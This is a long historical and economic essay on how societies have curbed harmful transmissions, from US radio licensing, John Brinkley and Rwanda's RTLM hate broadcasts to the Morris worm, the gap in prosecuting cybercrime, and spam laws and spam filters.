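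On 8 July the acting attorney general agreed that Hoover had no such powers, and the next day Hoover gave up and asked stations to regulate themselves. *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.*, a 1943 U.S. Supreme Court decision, contains the standard account of these years. Almost 200 new stations had opened by February 1927, on any frequency they liked, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power at will. The Court wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

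### How the Federal Radio Commission cleared the dial

President Coolidge signed the Radio Act of 1927 on 23 February, just over seven months after Hoover gave up trying to regulate radio. The Act set up a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant, refuse or decline to renew a licence according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences lasted at most three years and did not give the holder ownership of the frequency.

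Within the Federal Radio Commission's first nine months, two members died and a third resigned, and it had no regular engineering staff until August 1928. It faced 698 stations on 90 usable channels. The commission acknowledged in its *Second Annual Report* (1928) that its first reshuffle of stations, in June 1927, eased congestion in the cities but left rural listeners with whistling interference.

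The whistle occurred because two stations transmitting on nearly the same frequency produce a tone in any receiver within range of both, at a pitch equal to the difference between their frequencies. The commission allowed each station to drift by half a kilocycle, so if one was half a kilocycle high and another half a kilocycle low, listeners would hear a steady tone of 1,000 hertz even though both stations were obeying the rules. The signal that causes the tone travels much farther than an intelligible programme, especially at night, so the stations could be hundreds of miles apart. The remedy was to have fewer stations on each channel at the same time.

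Congress made the commission's job harder in March 1928 with an amendment that required an equal share of stations, power and airtime for each of five zones, although the Midwest had 206 stations and the South 116. In May the commission told 164 stations, 91 of them in the Midwest, to prove that they deserved to stay on the air. It held two weeks of hearings in July and decided the cases in August. Of the 164, 81 kept their licences unchanged, 12 lost much of their power, 4 went on probation and 5 survived by merging. The other 62 went off the air, 32 of them because they never made a case. The commission also shut down 13 portable stations, which had caused interference wherever they went.

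In September 1928 the Federal Radio Commission announced new frequencies, power limits and broadcasting hours for stations across the country, to take effect on 11 November. Forty channels went to powerful stations that could reach distant farms, and most of the others to regional and local stations. The commission predicted excellent reception on 80 percent of channels. Nobody published a measurement of reception before and after, so the station counts are the best evidence of what changed. The Broadcasters' Desktop Resource, a trade site, puts the reduction at 147, from 732 stations to 585. The commission's *Annual Report* (1933) counts 599 at the end of June 1933.

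| Date | Broadcasting stations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 1 with a regular service | Barnouw |
| 1922 | More than 500 opened during the year | Barnouw |
| November 1925 | Almost 600, with 175 more applying | U.S. Supreme Court |
| July 1926 to February 1927 | Almost 200 opened | U.S. Supreme Court |
| 1 July 1927 | 698 | Federal Radio Commission |
| 30 June 1933 | 599 | Federal Radio Commission |

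The lag was about six years counted from the crowding of 1922, or 28 months counted from July 1926, when Hoover gave up. Both are short compared with the lags in the telephone cases. The work was also cheap. The commission spent $92,545 in the year to June 1928, while broadcasting reached an estimated 40 million listeners. There were only about 700 stations, and each announced its name on the air.

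### John Brinkley and the Mexican border

John Brinkley became rich in Milford, Kansas, by implanting tissue from goats' testicles in men who hoped to recover their potency. From 1923 he had a radio station, KFKB. On its "Medical Question Box" programme, he read out listeners' letters about their symptoms, diagnosed people he had never met, and prescribed his own numbered medicines. Druggists who stocked them paid him a share of each sale.

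The commission refused to renew KFKB's licence in June 1930, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in February 1931. The magazine Radio Doings quoted the court as saying that "broadcasting should not be a mere adjunct of a particular business". The court said this was not censorship, because the commission had not stopped any programme in advance and had only reviewed the station's record at renewal. Kansas revoked Brinkley's medical licence in the same period.

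So Brinkley got a Mexican licence for a station at Villa Acuña, across the Rio Grande from Del Rio, Texas, which eventually ran at several times the power that American regulators normally allowed. Mexico had little reason to help the United States, which had reserved six of the broadcast band's 96 channels for Canada and shared eleven more with it, but had set aside none for Mexico.

At first Brinkley spoke to the Mexican transmitter by telephone line from the United States. Congress closed that route in the Communications Act of 1934, which required a permit to feed programmes to a foreign station whose signal came back into the country. Prosecutors used the provision against others, as in *United States v. Baker* (S.D. Tex. 1936). Brinkley instead recorded his talks on discs and sent them over the border.

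In 1937 the countries of North America signed a treaty in Havana that gave Mexico its own share of clear channels. It took effect in March 1941, and Mexico closed Brinkley's station that year. By then he also faced liability. He had lost a libel suit in 1939 against a medical editor who called him a quack, former patients sued, and he went bankrupt in 1941. Licensing took him off the air in Kansas within a few months, but his broadcasts to American listeners did not end until eleven years after the refusal, and some of his patients had died by then.

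### Could property rights have done the work?

In 1943 the Supreme Court treated licensing as unavoidable because there were more would-be broadcasters than frequencies. The economist Ronald Coase thought this was a mistake, pointing out in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that almost everything people use is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, and governments deal with this by letting someone own the land and sell it.

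Suppose a station earns $30,000 a year on a clear frequency, and a newcomer could earn $20,000 on it but would ruin the first station's reception. If the first station owns the frequency, the newcomer can't offer enough to buy it. If the newcomer owns it, the first station will pay between $20,000 and $30,000 for the newcomer to stay silent. The first station ends up using the frequency either way, as long as bargaining costs little. Now suppose a $5,000 antenna would let both broadcast. Together they would make $45,000 after paying for it, so they have a reason to buy it. A regulator who simply banned interference would keep the newcomer off the air and lose the extra $15,000. Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) describes Coase's aim as getting the most out of the spectrum rather than minimizing interference.

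Thomas Hazlett, also an economist, agreed with Coase's policy but not his history. Coase believed that lawmakers had misunderstood the problem, whereas Hazlett argued in 1990 that they had understood it, because a court had just shown them the alternative. The Chicago Tribune's station had used a wavelength of 302.8 metres since December 1925. The following September a rival moved to within 50 kilocycles of it, according to a case summary by StudyBuddy Pro, a site for law students. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on its station and had an audience that knew where to find it. In November an Illinois court ordered the rival to stay further from the Tribune's wavelength.

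That took about two months. Three weeks later Congress passed a resolution requiring anyone who wanted a licence to give up any claim to own a wavelength. In Hazlett's view, established broadcasters accepted regulation in return for protection from newcomers, while politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. He also suspects that Hoover, who never appealed the Zenith ruling, let the chaos grow to force Congress to act.

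Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that lawmakers knew about property rights, but argue that they refused them for fear that a few companies would buy up the frequencies and control what the public heard. Lawmakers did not have this fear about newspapers, because anyone with a press could start another one. Hoover was already warning Congress in 1924 against letting a single group control broadcasting. Moss and Fein allow that this concern could have been cover for selfish motives, but they find little in the record to suggest it. Nobody can know what the lawmakers privately wanted, and both motives could have been at work.

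The courts could probably have handled the number of disputes. If 698 stations were spread evenly over 90 channels, almost 2,400 pairs of stations would share a frequency. Most would not have needed a trial, since a few clear rulings for the earlier user would have led the others to settle. But an Illinois judge had limited power over a station in Iowa and none over one in Mexico. Listeners, who suffered most from the whistling, would not have been parties to the settlements.

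Broadcasters met Shavell's conditions for liability better than most. They had a fixed address and usually some money, and their victims knew who was interfering. Courts might well have managed the broadcasters of 1926, though more slowly than Hazlett suggests. Courts would have done much worse with the amateurs of 1909, who were anonymous and often schoolboys, and whose hoaxes put lives at risk.

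Later policy partly followed Coase. In 1994 the FCC, which had replaced the radio commission in 1934, began auctioning some licences. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate that competitive bidding has averted about $17 billion in losses to the American economy, and note that policy stopped well short of full property rights. Winners still hold licences with conditions, so the auctions are good evidence that regulators can use prices to choose among applicants, but weaker evidence that a country can do without requiring permission beforehand.

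### What licensing cost

The 1927 act barred the commission from censoring programmes, but its power over renewals gave it influence over them anyway. After KFKB, the commission refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles station run by Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher who attacked Catholics, Jews and city officials on the air. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1932 in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n*, citing Brinkley's case, so a precedent about prescribing medicine over the radio was applied to religious and political attacks. In 1943 the Supreme Court said that the regulator had to do more than direct traffic and bore "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". Licensing did not guarantee decent broadcasting. In Rwanda, a station that was on the air legally helped to organise mass killing.

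Licensing also hurt competition. From 1922 the Commerce Department's licences barred amateurs from broadcasting music, news or speeches, which closed off the cheapest way into broadcasting early. In November 1928 the commission reassigned WCFL, the station of Chicago's labour unions, and later refused its request for a change of licence. The unions challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit in *Chicago Federation of Labor v. Federal Radio Commission* (1930). The commission also ended the licences of two Illinois stations and gave their frequency to one in Gary, Indiana, largely because Illinois had more than its quota. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this decision in 1933.

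In the year to June 1933 the commission authorised 15 new broadcasting stations and deleted 22. It also authorised 14,796 new amateur stations, which could not compete for an audience.

### Approving equipment before sale

The FCC now controls most radio by regulating devices before they reach users. Until 1968 it could act against someone whose device caused interference, but not against the company that had sold thousands of identical ones. Congress then let it set standards for devices and ban the manufacture, import or sale of any that fail them.

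The maker of a phone or a Wi-Fi router sends a sample to an accredited laboratory, which measures its frequency, its power and any stray signals. An FCC-recognised private certifier checks the results and grants approval, and the device gets an identification number. Certifiers must later test a sample of approved products. Makers of many devices that give off radio energy only as a by-product can test them and declare compliance themselves.

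The buyer of a Wi-Fi router needs no licence. The FCC approves each model once, and millions of people then use it, though anyone whose router causes harmful interference must stop using it. The system takes little work to run because a laboratory can measure interference before anyone buys the product, and the result holds for every unit of that model.

The FCC has since used its approval power for more than preventing interference. In November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds. It also still polices equipment after it goes on sale, because some sellers never apply for approval. In 2016 it fined C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese online retailer, $34.9 million for marketing signal jammers to Americans, after undercover staff had bought ten.

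## Hate broadcasts in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station in Rwanda, went on the air in July 1993 under an agreement with the government. From April to July 1994 its presenters called on listeners to kill the Tutsi minority, and sometimes told them where to find particular people. No authority took the station off the air in that time. An international tribunal jailed one of its presenters in 2000 and convicted its founders in 2003.

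Tutsi made up about a tenth of Rwanda's population, and the Hutu majority had controlled the government since independence in 1962. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, invaded from Uganda. The two sides signed a peace agreement in August 1993 that required President Juvénal Habyarimana to share power, which extremists in his government and army opposed. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down his plane. Within hours soldiers and militias set up roadblocks in Kigali, the capital, and began killing Tutsi, along with Hutu politicians likely to resist. The soldiers and militias had killed at least 500,000 people by the time the RPF won the war in July.

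### Who owned the station and who tried to restrain it

Until 1993 the government's Radio Rwanda had been the only legal station in the country. RTLM offered popular music, phone-in shows and gossip, and soon became more popular. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a UN court, tried the station's founders. According to the summary of its judgment in *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003), members of the ruling party owned most of the company, and Habyarimana was the largest shareholder. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a foreign ministry official, controlled its management. Until 1992 Nahimana had directed the state agency that regulated the media.

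The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, tried to enforce RTLM's agreement with the government. He wrote to the station in October 1993 and called its managers to meetings in November and February 1994, where he complained that it was promoting ethnic division. Nahimana and Barayagwiza admitted that presenters had made mistakes and promised to correct them. After the second meeting, presenters mocked Rucogoza on air for being unable to stop them. He was about to take the case to the Council of Ministers when killers came to his house on 7 April and murdered him, his wife and eight of their children. When RTLM reported his death, it called him an accomplice of the enemy.

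The country's chief prosecutor, Alphonse Nkubito, also started legal action against RTLM over a March 1994 broadcast that accused him of plotting to kill the president. UN protection kept him alive after 6 April.

### What the presenters said

RTLM was naming supposed RPF accomplices before the genocide began. In *Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze* (2003), the judges recount testimony from a tenant of one of the people it named, Daniel Kabaka, a Tutsi. In March a presenter accused Kabaka of giving money to the rebels. Attackers threw a grenade into his house on 7 or 8 April, and within days gendarmes shot him dead and fatally wounded his 12-year-old daughter. It is hard to know how much the broadcast contributed, because the state had already arrested Kabaka as a suspected accomplice in 1990, and the killers in his neighbourhood carried a list and checked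 identity cards.

The link is much closer in another case. On 12 April an RTLM presenter visited the Islamic Cultural Centre, where hundreds of unarmed Tutsi had taken refuge, and asked some young Hutu why they were bringing food to "Inyenzi" (cockroaches). About an hour later, a colleague said on air that there were armed Inyenzi in the building and that the army should know. Soldiers and militiamen surrounded the building the next morning and killed almost everyone. A witness found six survivors, three of whom then died.

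Presenters also called Tutsi out of hiding. One broadcast invited "patriotic" Tutsi to join their Hutu neighbours at the roadblocks, and another told listeners to look for the enemy there. By June the presenter Kantano Habimana was telling listeners to exterminate the rebels because they belonged to one ethnic group, and describing how to recognise them by their height and nose.

### The proposal to jam RTLM

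Human rights groups and members of the US Congress wanted the United States to jam the station by transmitting on its frequency so that receivers couldn't pick it up. In late April the State Department asked the Pentagon to look into jamming. On 5 May Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's policy chief, advised the White House against it, calling it "an ineffective and expensive mechanism that will not accomplish the objective", as quoted in The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*. He thought it would be wiser to help the relief effort.

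Senator Edward Kennedy asked again about jamming the broadcasts on 1 June. The Pentagon set out its objections in a memo of 9 June, one of the papers released as the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). No ground transmitter outside Rwanda could jam the broadcasts, so the work would need an Air National Guard aircraft called Commando Solo, which cost about $8,500 an hour. The plane could barely defend itself and would have to operate around the clock until the massacres ended. Government lawyers believed that jamming by the United States alone would break international agreements on radio transmission. The UN would probably need a mandate under Chapter VII of its charter, which allows the Security Council to impose measures by force. Either way, whoever did the jamming would no longer look neutral.

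The cost was the weakest of these reasons. At $8,500 an hour, jamming around the clock would have cost $204,000 a day, or about $12 million for the 60 days between Wisner's memo and the fall of Kigali on 4 July. Bases, protection and spare aircraft would have added to the bill, but in July the State Department alone was giving the UN $19 million for relief. The legal difficulty was real, but governments could have overcome it. On 22 June the Security Council approved a French military intervention in Rwanda, a far larger intrusion than jamming a radio station. The danger to the crew and the doubts about whether jamming would work deserve more weight.

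Ferroggiaro's (2001) collection of declassified American documents records what the United States did instead. On 22 April the White House publicly named four Rwandan military leaders and called on them to end the violence. A State Department official told Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, who was coordinating the genocide, to stop the killings. At the UN, American diplomats pressed for the peacekeepers to leave, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to withdraw all but a small number of them. A large American relief operation began in late July, after the killing had ended.

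On one day in mid-May, RTLM appealed for an end to the killing, apparently because the UN human rights commissioner was visiting. Human rights organisations noted a marked drop in civilian deaths that day, and the killing picked up again when the commissioner left and the old broadcasts resumed. This suggests that jamming could have reduced the killing, but the militias' leaders had the same reason as the presenters to hold back during the visit.

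### How much difference did the broadcasts make?

The best-known attempt to measure RTLM's effect is the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). Simply comparing villages with and without a signal would be misleading, because RTLM's main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, where the extremists had their political base. Yanagizawa-Drott used software to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country, and from that calculated the share of each village that could receive RTLM. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local district, adjusting for distance from the transmitter, altitude and hilliness. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to stand between a village and the transmitter, which should have been unrelated to how violent the villagers were.

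The measure of violence was the number of people prosecuted in each village by the gacaca courts, the community courts that Rwanda set up for genocide cases. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for killings and assaults by other civilians. The statistical model related the logarithm of prosecutions to reception, with a coefficient of about 0.5, so a village with complete reception would have about 1.65 times as many prosecutions as one with none (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). But few villages had good reception. A more typical difference between villages was 23 percentage points of coverage, which would mean about 12% more prosecutions (e^(0.5 × 0.23) ≈ 1.12).

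Militia prosecutions in a village also rose when other villages within ten kilometres had reception, whether or not the village itself did. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 16,000 militia prosecutions to this spread and only 6,000 to reception in the militiamen's own villages. Including the effect on other civilians, he attributed the prosecution of about 51,000 people, a tenth of everyone prosecuted, to the broadcasts. Reception of Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no measurable difference, so the effect seems to have come from RTLM's content rather than from radio reception itself. A household survey also found more deaths among the children of women living where RTLM reception was better.

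The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that radio was not a main cause of the genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* summarises the evidence. The genocide was nationwide, but RTLM's signal probably did not reach the whole country, and the places where killing began early do not match any plausible map of its range. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. Straus had interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons in 2002. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most had joined after local officials or groups of violent men recruited them in person.

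Straus's evidence has gaps too. Only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed definitely come from the worst month, so the absence of extreme broadcasts may partly reflect which tapes survived. Convicted killers may also misremember or lie about their reasons, although blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse. Straus also found that RTLM prompted some attacks, especially around Kigali, and that perpetrators who said radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence. He thinks the station helped extremists coordinate and showed people who was in charge.

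Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus agree that most participation had causes other than the broadcasts, and Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that militias spread the broadcasts' effect to nearby villages fits Straus's account of recruitment in person. Their main factual disagreement is about the transmitters' power. Yanagizawa-Drott used a government agency's figures of 1,000 watts for Mount Muhe and 100 watts for Kigali, but Straus cites a technician's testimony that Mount Muhe had the weaker transmitter. If the technician was right, much of Yanagizawa-Drott's predicted reception in the countryside is wrong.

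Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is not the same as listening. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to work in the fields, and Danning suggests that Rwandans may have done so too, often on slopes with a better signal than their homes. Rwandans without a radio also went to other people's houses to listen. One militiaman spent his mornings on a shop roof with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of households, but Yanagizawa-Drott's model gave reception to only about 20% of the population. When Danning removed RTLM reception from the model, it predicted which of two villages had more prosecutions just as well, with 64.5% accuracy against 64.4%. Danning wrote the article while employed by the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education,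 an American free-speech group, in a post funded by a John Templeton Foundation grant.

The objection about listening could also imply a larger effect, because comparing villages would understate the effect of RTLM if people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway. Danning's suggestion that terrain may have influenced where people settled is more damaging. If it did, the differences in reception caused by the hills were not effectively random. The prediction test is a reason for caution, but a cause behind a tenth of participation could easily make little difference to a ranking of villages. It is plausible that RTLM caused around a tenth of participation, with a wide margin of error.

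Jamming the broadcasts would not have stopped the genocide, but it might have saved thousands of lives if it had started in the first days. Most of the victims were already dead by 5 May, when Wisner, a Pentagon official, advised against it.

### The Media Case

In the Media Case, the ICTR tried Nahimana and Barayagwiza together with Hassan Ngeze, editor of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. Nahimana testified that radicals had taken over RTLM after 6 April and that he was revolted by broadcasts suggesting that Tutsi in general should die. The judges noted that he had successfully intervened in late June or early July, when presenters were attacking the UN force and its commander, and took this as evidence that he could also have stopped the calls to kill.

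On 3 December 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted all three men of genocide, conspiracy, incitement to genocide and crimes against humanity. Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences. The tribunal reduced Barayagwiza's sentence to 35 years because his rights had been violated before the trial.

The appeal judges overturned much of this in *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007). They held that RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that prosecutors had not proved that these directly incited genocide. Nahimana remained guilty of incitement and persecution because he had failed to stop the broadcasts after that date. Barayagwiza's remaining convictions concerned his political party and its militia, not the station. *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007), a news report, gives the reduced sentences as 30 years for Nahimana,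 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze.

The appeal ruling shows how late the criminal law on incitement to genocide applied. Closing RTLM might have done the most good before April, but the judges did not find that the station had committed that crime by then. Rucogoza's complaint that RTLM was breaking its agreement with the government covered the months before April, but he could not get the agreement enforced.

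### Why nobody stopped the station

RTLM should have been easier to police than telephone fraud, because its presenters gave their names on air, its shareholders and managers were known, and it depended on two transmitters. Like American officials after 1927, the government could set conditions for a broadcaster and take it off the air for breaking them. But Rucogoza served a president who was RTLM's largest shareholder, whereas the commission that refused to renew John Brinkley's licence in Kansas didn't answer to Brinkley. After 6 April, licensing and prosecution both depended on a government whose leaders wanted the broadcasts to continue.

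The outside authorities were compromised or unwilling to act. Rwanda held a seat on the Security Council in 1994, so its ambassador attended the debates about withdrawing the peacekeepers and reported back to the government that was carrying out the genocide. In September, the defeated extremists were still broadcasting, but the UN refused to jam them because it wanted to remain neutral, according to the Department of Defense's *Rwanda Taskforce Documents*.

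RTLM stopped broadcasting about nine months after Rucogoza's first letter, because the RPF won the war. The trials established who was responsible, which mattered to survivors. But punishment could have protected the victims of 1994 only by deterring the broadcasters, and people who expect to control the courts have little reason to fear being punished.

The creation of the tribunal in November 1994 did not quickly deter others either. By July 1995, while the tribunal was still getting organised, Hutu extremists were running an anti-Tutsi station near the border between Burundi and Zaire. This time Pentagon staff suggested that, if local forces couldn't find and destroy the transmitter, the United States should help Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and train people to use it.

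## Spam, computer intrusion and attacks for hire

RTLM's presenters gave their names on the air, and the people with the power to stop them chose not to. Misuse of the internet has mostly been hard to stop even when the authorities wanted to. Police in most countries want to catch people who break into computers, but intruders work through other people's machines and often live where foreign police can't reach them. Governments and companies have therefore also tried technical defences and pressured the hosts, banks and other firms that abusers need.

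### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) onto the internet, which then linked mainly universities, laboratories and military sites. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the network's security was. The worm got in through bugs in two common programs, one for email and one called finger that gave out information about users. It also exploited a feature that let one computer trust another, and it guessed passwords.

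Morris didn't want the worm to disrupt anything, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a machine always report a copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven when a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. An infected computer checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, all using processing time, until it slowed to a halt. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver it in time.

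The worm is usually said to have reached 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, but nobody counted them. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later recalled that someone had guessed that about 60,000 computers were connected and that the worm might have reached 10% of them. The cost is also uncertain. The judges put it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and *The Morris Worm* puts the total between $100,000 and millions of dollars.

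Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within about a day. Finding its author took some luck. A friend of Morris phoned the New York Times to explain that it had been an accident, and let slip the initials "rtm". The reporter looked them up using finger, one of the programs the worm had attacked, and got Morris's full name.

In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that the government also had to prove that he meant to cause the loss. The judges ruled that it was enough that he meant to get in, because the 1984 law that the act replaced had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the damage, and Congress had kept the requirement only for the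 access. Morris also argued that he had merely gone beyond his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that he had used holes in the mail and finger programs to enter computers where he had no account.

Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Congress has since created separate offences for damage that an intruder causes deliberately, recklessly or otherwise. All of them still require that a person meant to do something to a computer, which is harder to prove when an AI agent chose the steps.

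DARPA, the Defense Department agency that had paid for the early internet, responded within weeks by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports of break-ins, told software makers about flaws and published warnings with advice on fixes. They logged six incidents in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003, then stopped publishing the count because automated attacks had become so common that it meant little.

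CERT could not make anyone install a fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later, but the worm still hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), a study by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the American think tank Third Way. Software makers did better when they stopped relying on users to protect themselves. In August 2004 Microsoft began turning on the Windows XP firewall by default, which closed the route that several earlier worms had used.

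### Why so few intruders go to prison

Victims in the United States reported $20.877 billion in online crime losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597. Fraud, in which criminals trick people rather than break into their machines, accounted for 85% of the losses. The true total is higher because many victims never report their losses.

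Arrests are harder to count. The FBI's main summary of American crime long had no category for computer crime, though it had categories for vagrancy and drunkenness, as the list in the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) shows. Eoyang and her colleagues combined records from the FBI, the Secret Service and 6,849 state and local agencies and found fewer than 1,000 arrests for 2016. Victims made 298,728 complaints that year, so there was about one arrest for every 300 complaints, or 0.3%. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the rate per crime is 0.05%.

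The estimate is rough because the arrests are mostly for hacking, while the complaints include every sort of online swindle. One arrest can also end a campaign with thousands of victims, so a prolific criminal runs a greater risk than 0.3% suggests. For comparison, American police solved about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in 2016. Even ten times the estimated rate for online crime would be far below either of those.

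Prison sentences are even rarer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) counts 525 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for crimes in which they used hacking, or about 66 a year, with no clear trend.

Borders explain much of this. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia, China or dozens of other countries, and requests for evidence from abroad often take so long that the data is gone before anyone answers. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* points out that recent successes have depended on where the defendant was. Ransomware gangs lock victims' files and demand payment. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated for such gangs, was sentenced to eight and a half years in May 2026 after Georgia handed him over. American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev in 2024 with running LockBit, a gang that took more than $500 million from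 over 2,000 victims, but he is probably still in Russia.

Treaties have helped only where governments already cooperate. More than 80 countries have ratified the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but Russia and China have not. A newer United Nations convention had 74 signatories by mid-2026, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

Where police can't make arrests, they have targeted servers instead. In February 2024 police in several countries seized LockBit's network, and ransom payments to the gang fell by 79% over the following months. But the number of gangs claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, so other criminals probably took over much of the business.

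Banks can sometimes recover stolen money. In 2025 the FBI froze $679 million, about 3% of reported losses, by alerting banks soon after victims reported a fraud. Freezing money can help victims whose attackers are never brought to court, but only if the victims report the fraud quickly.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has also done harm. Its wording was broad enough to threaten people who look for security flaws in order to report them, and CERT's warnings depend on those people. In 2011 prosecutors used the act against Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles over MIT's network. He killed himself in January 2013, before his trial. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a policeman who had looked up a number plate for money did not break it, because he was entitled to use the database. In 2022, 36 years after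 Congress passed the act, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith.

### A spam law and a spam filter

Commercial junk email, or spam, became a widespread nuisance in the mid-1990s. Congress passed a law against it, the CAN-SPAM Act, in December 2003. The act lets companies send commercial email to people who never asked for it, provided that they give a postal address, stop within ten business days when the recipient objects and don't disguise who they are. It took effect on 1 January 2004 and overrode most state laws on spam, including a stricter Californian law, due to start the same day, that would have required the recipient's consent first.

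The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the CAN-SPAM Act, but ordinary recipients can't. Like the robocall rules, the act worked on companies that wanted to stay legal. Most large retailers now offer a working unsubscribe link, but sellers of counterfeit pills have no reason to. Congress also asked the commission to consider a national do-not-email list like the one for telephone calls. The commission advised against it in June 2004 because spammers would have used the list to find working addresses, and nobody could reliably tell who had sent a message.

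Courts could award enormous sums that plaintiffs never collected. In November 2008 a federal judge in California ordered a Montreal spammer to pay Facebook $873 million, and the spammer went bankrupt. Shavell's point about defendants who can't pay applies to almost every professional spammer.

Filters did much more. Early ones checked the sender's IP address against lists of known spammers, who evaded them by changing addresses. Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) proposed filters that learn from the words in each user's own mail.

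Suppose that, judging by past mail, a message containing the word "pills" has a 90% chance of being spam and one containing "unsubscribe" has an 80% chance. If the two words are independent clues, and a message is equally likely to be spam or not before the filter reads it, the chance that a message containing both is spam is (0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 97%. If it also contains the name of the user's sister, and messages with her name have a 1% chance of being spam, the chance falls to about 27% and the filter lets the message through. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand and blocked no wanted mail.

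Large email providers could filter better because millions of users were marking messages as spam, and each report helped protect everyone else. Providers later added checks that a message really came from the domain it claimed. Filtering succeeded where the law didn't, mainly because it doesn't require anyone to identify spammers, take them to court or persuade a foreign government to help.

Spam still makes up nearly half of all email, but filters have moved the harm from readers to email providers, which pay to block it. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including the cost of defences, while spammers and their merchants had worldwide sales of about $200 million a year. Filters also discard some wanted mail, and small organisations that run their own mail servers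 now depend on a few big providers to accept their messages. It took about ten years after the first commercial spam for filters to make an ordinary inbox usable.

### What a spammer earns

Whether raising spammers' costs could work depended on their profits, which nobody outside the business knew. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues at two Californian universities, describes how they found a way to measure those profits in 2008. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked home computers) that sent spam on its operators' orders. Storm passed its orders through intermediate machines, some of which the researchers ran. They changed the links in the messages passing through, which Storm would have sent anyway, so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of the spammers' pharmacy that the researchers controlled. The site displayed an error when a visitor tried to pay,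 so nobody lost money or handed over a card number.

The altered messages went to about 347.6 million addresses over 19 days in March and April 2008. The receiving mail servers accepted some 82.7 million, or 24%, and filters caught most of those. Fewer than one in 10,000 reached the inbox in the team's Gmail test accounts. About 10,500 people visited the site. Of these, 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent, and nearly all of them chose products for male potency.

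The 28 orders came to $2,732, or about $144 a day. The researchers controlled about 1.5% of Storm's output, so the whole network would have taken in about $9,600 a day ($144 ÷ 0.015), or roughly $3.5 million a year. This estimate is based on 28 customers of one pharmacy in one month, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

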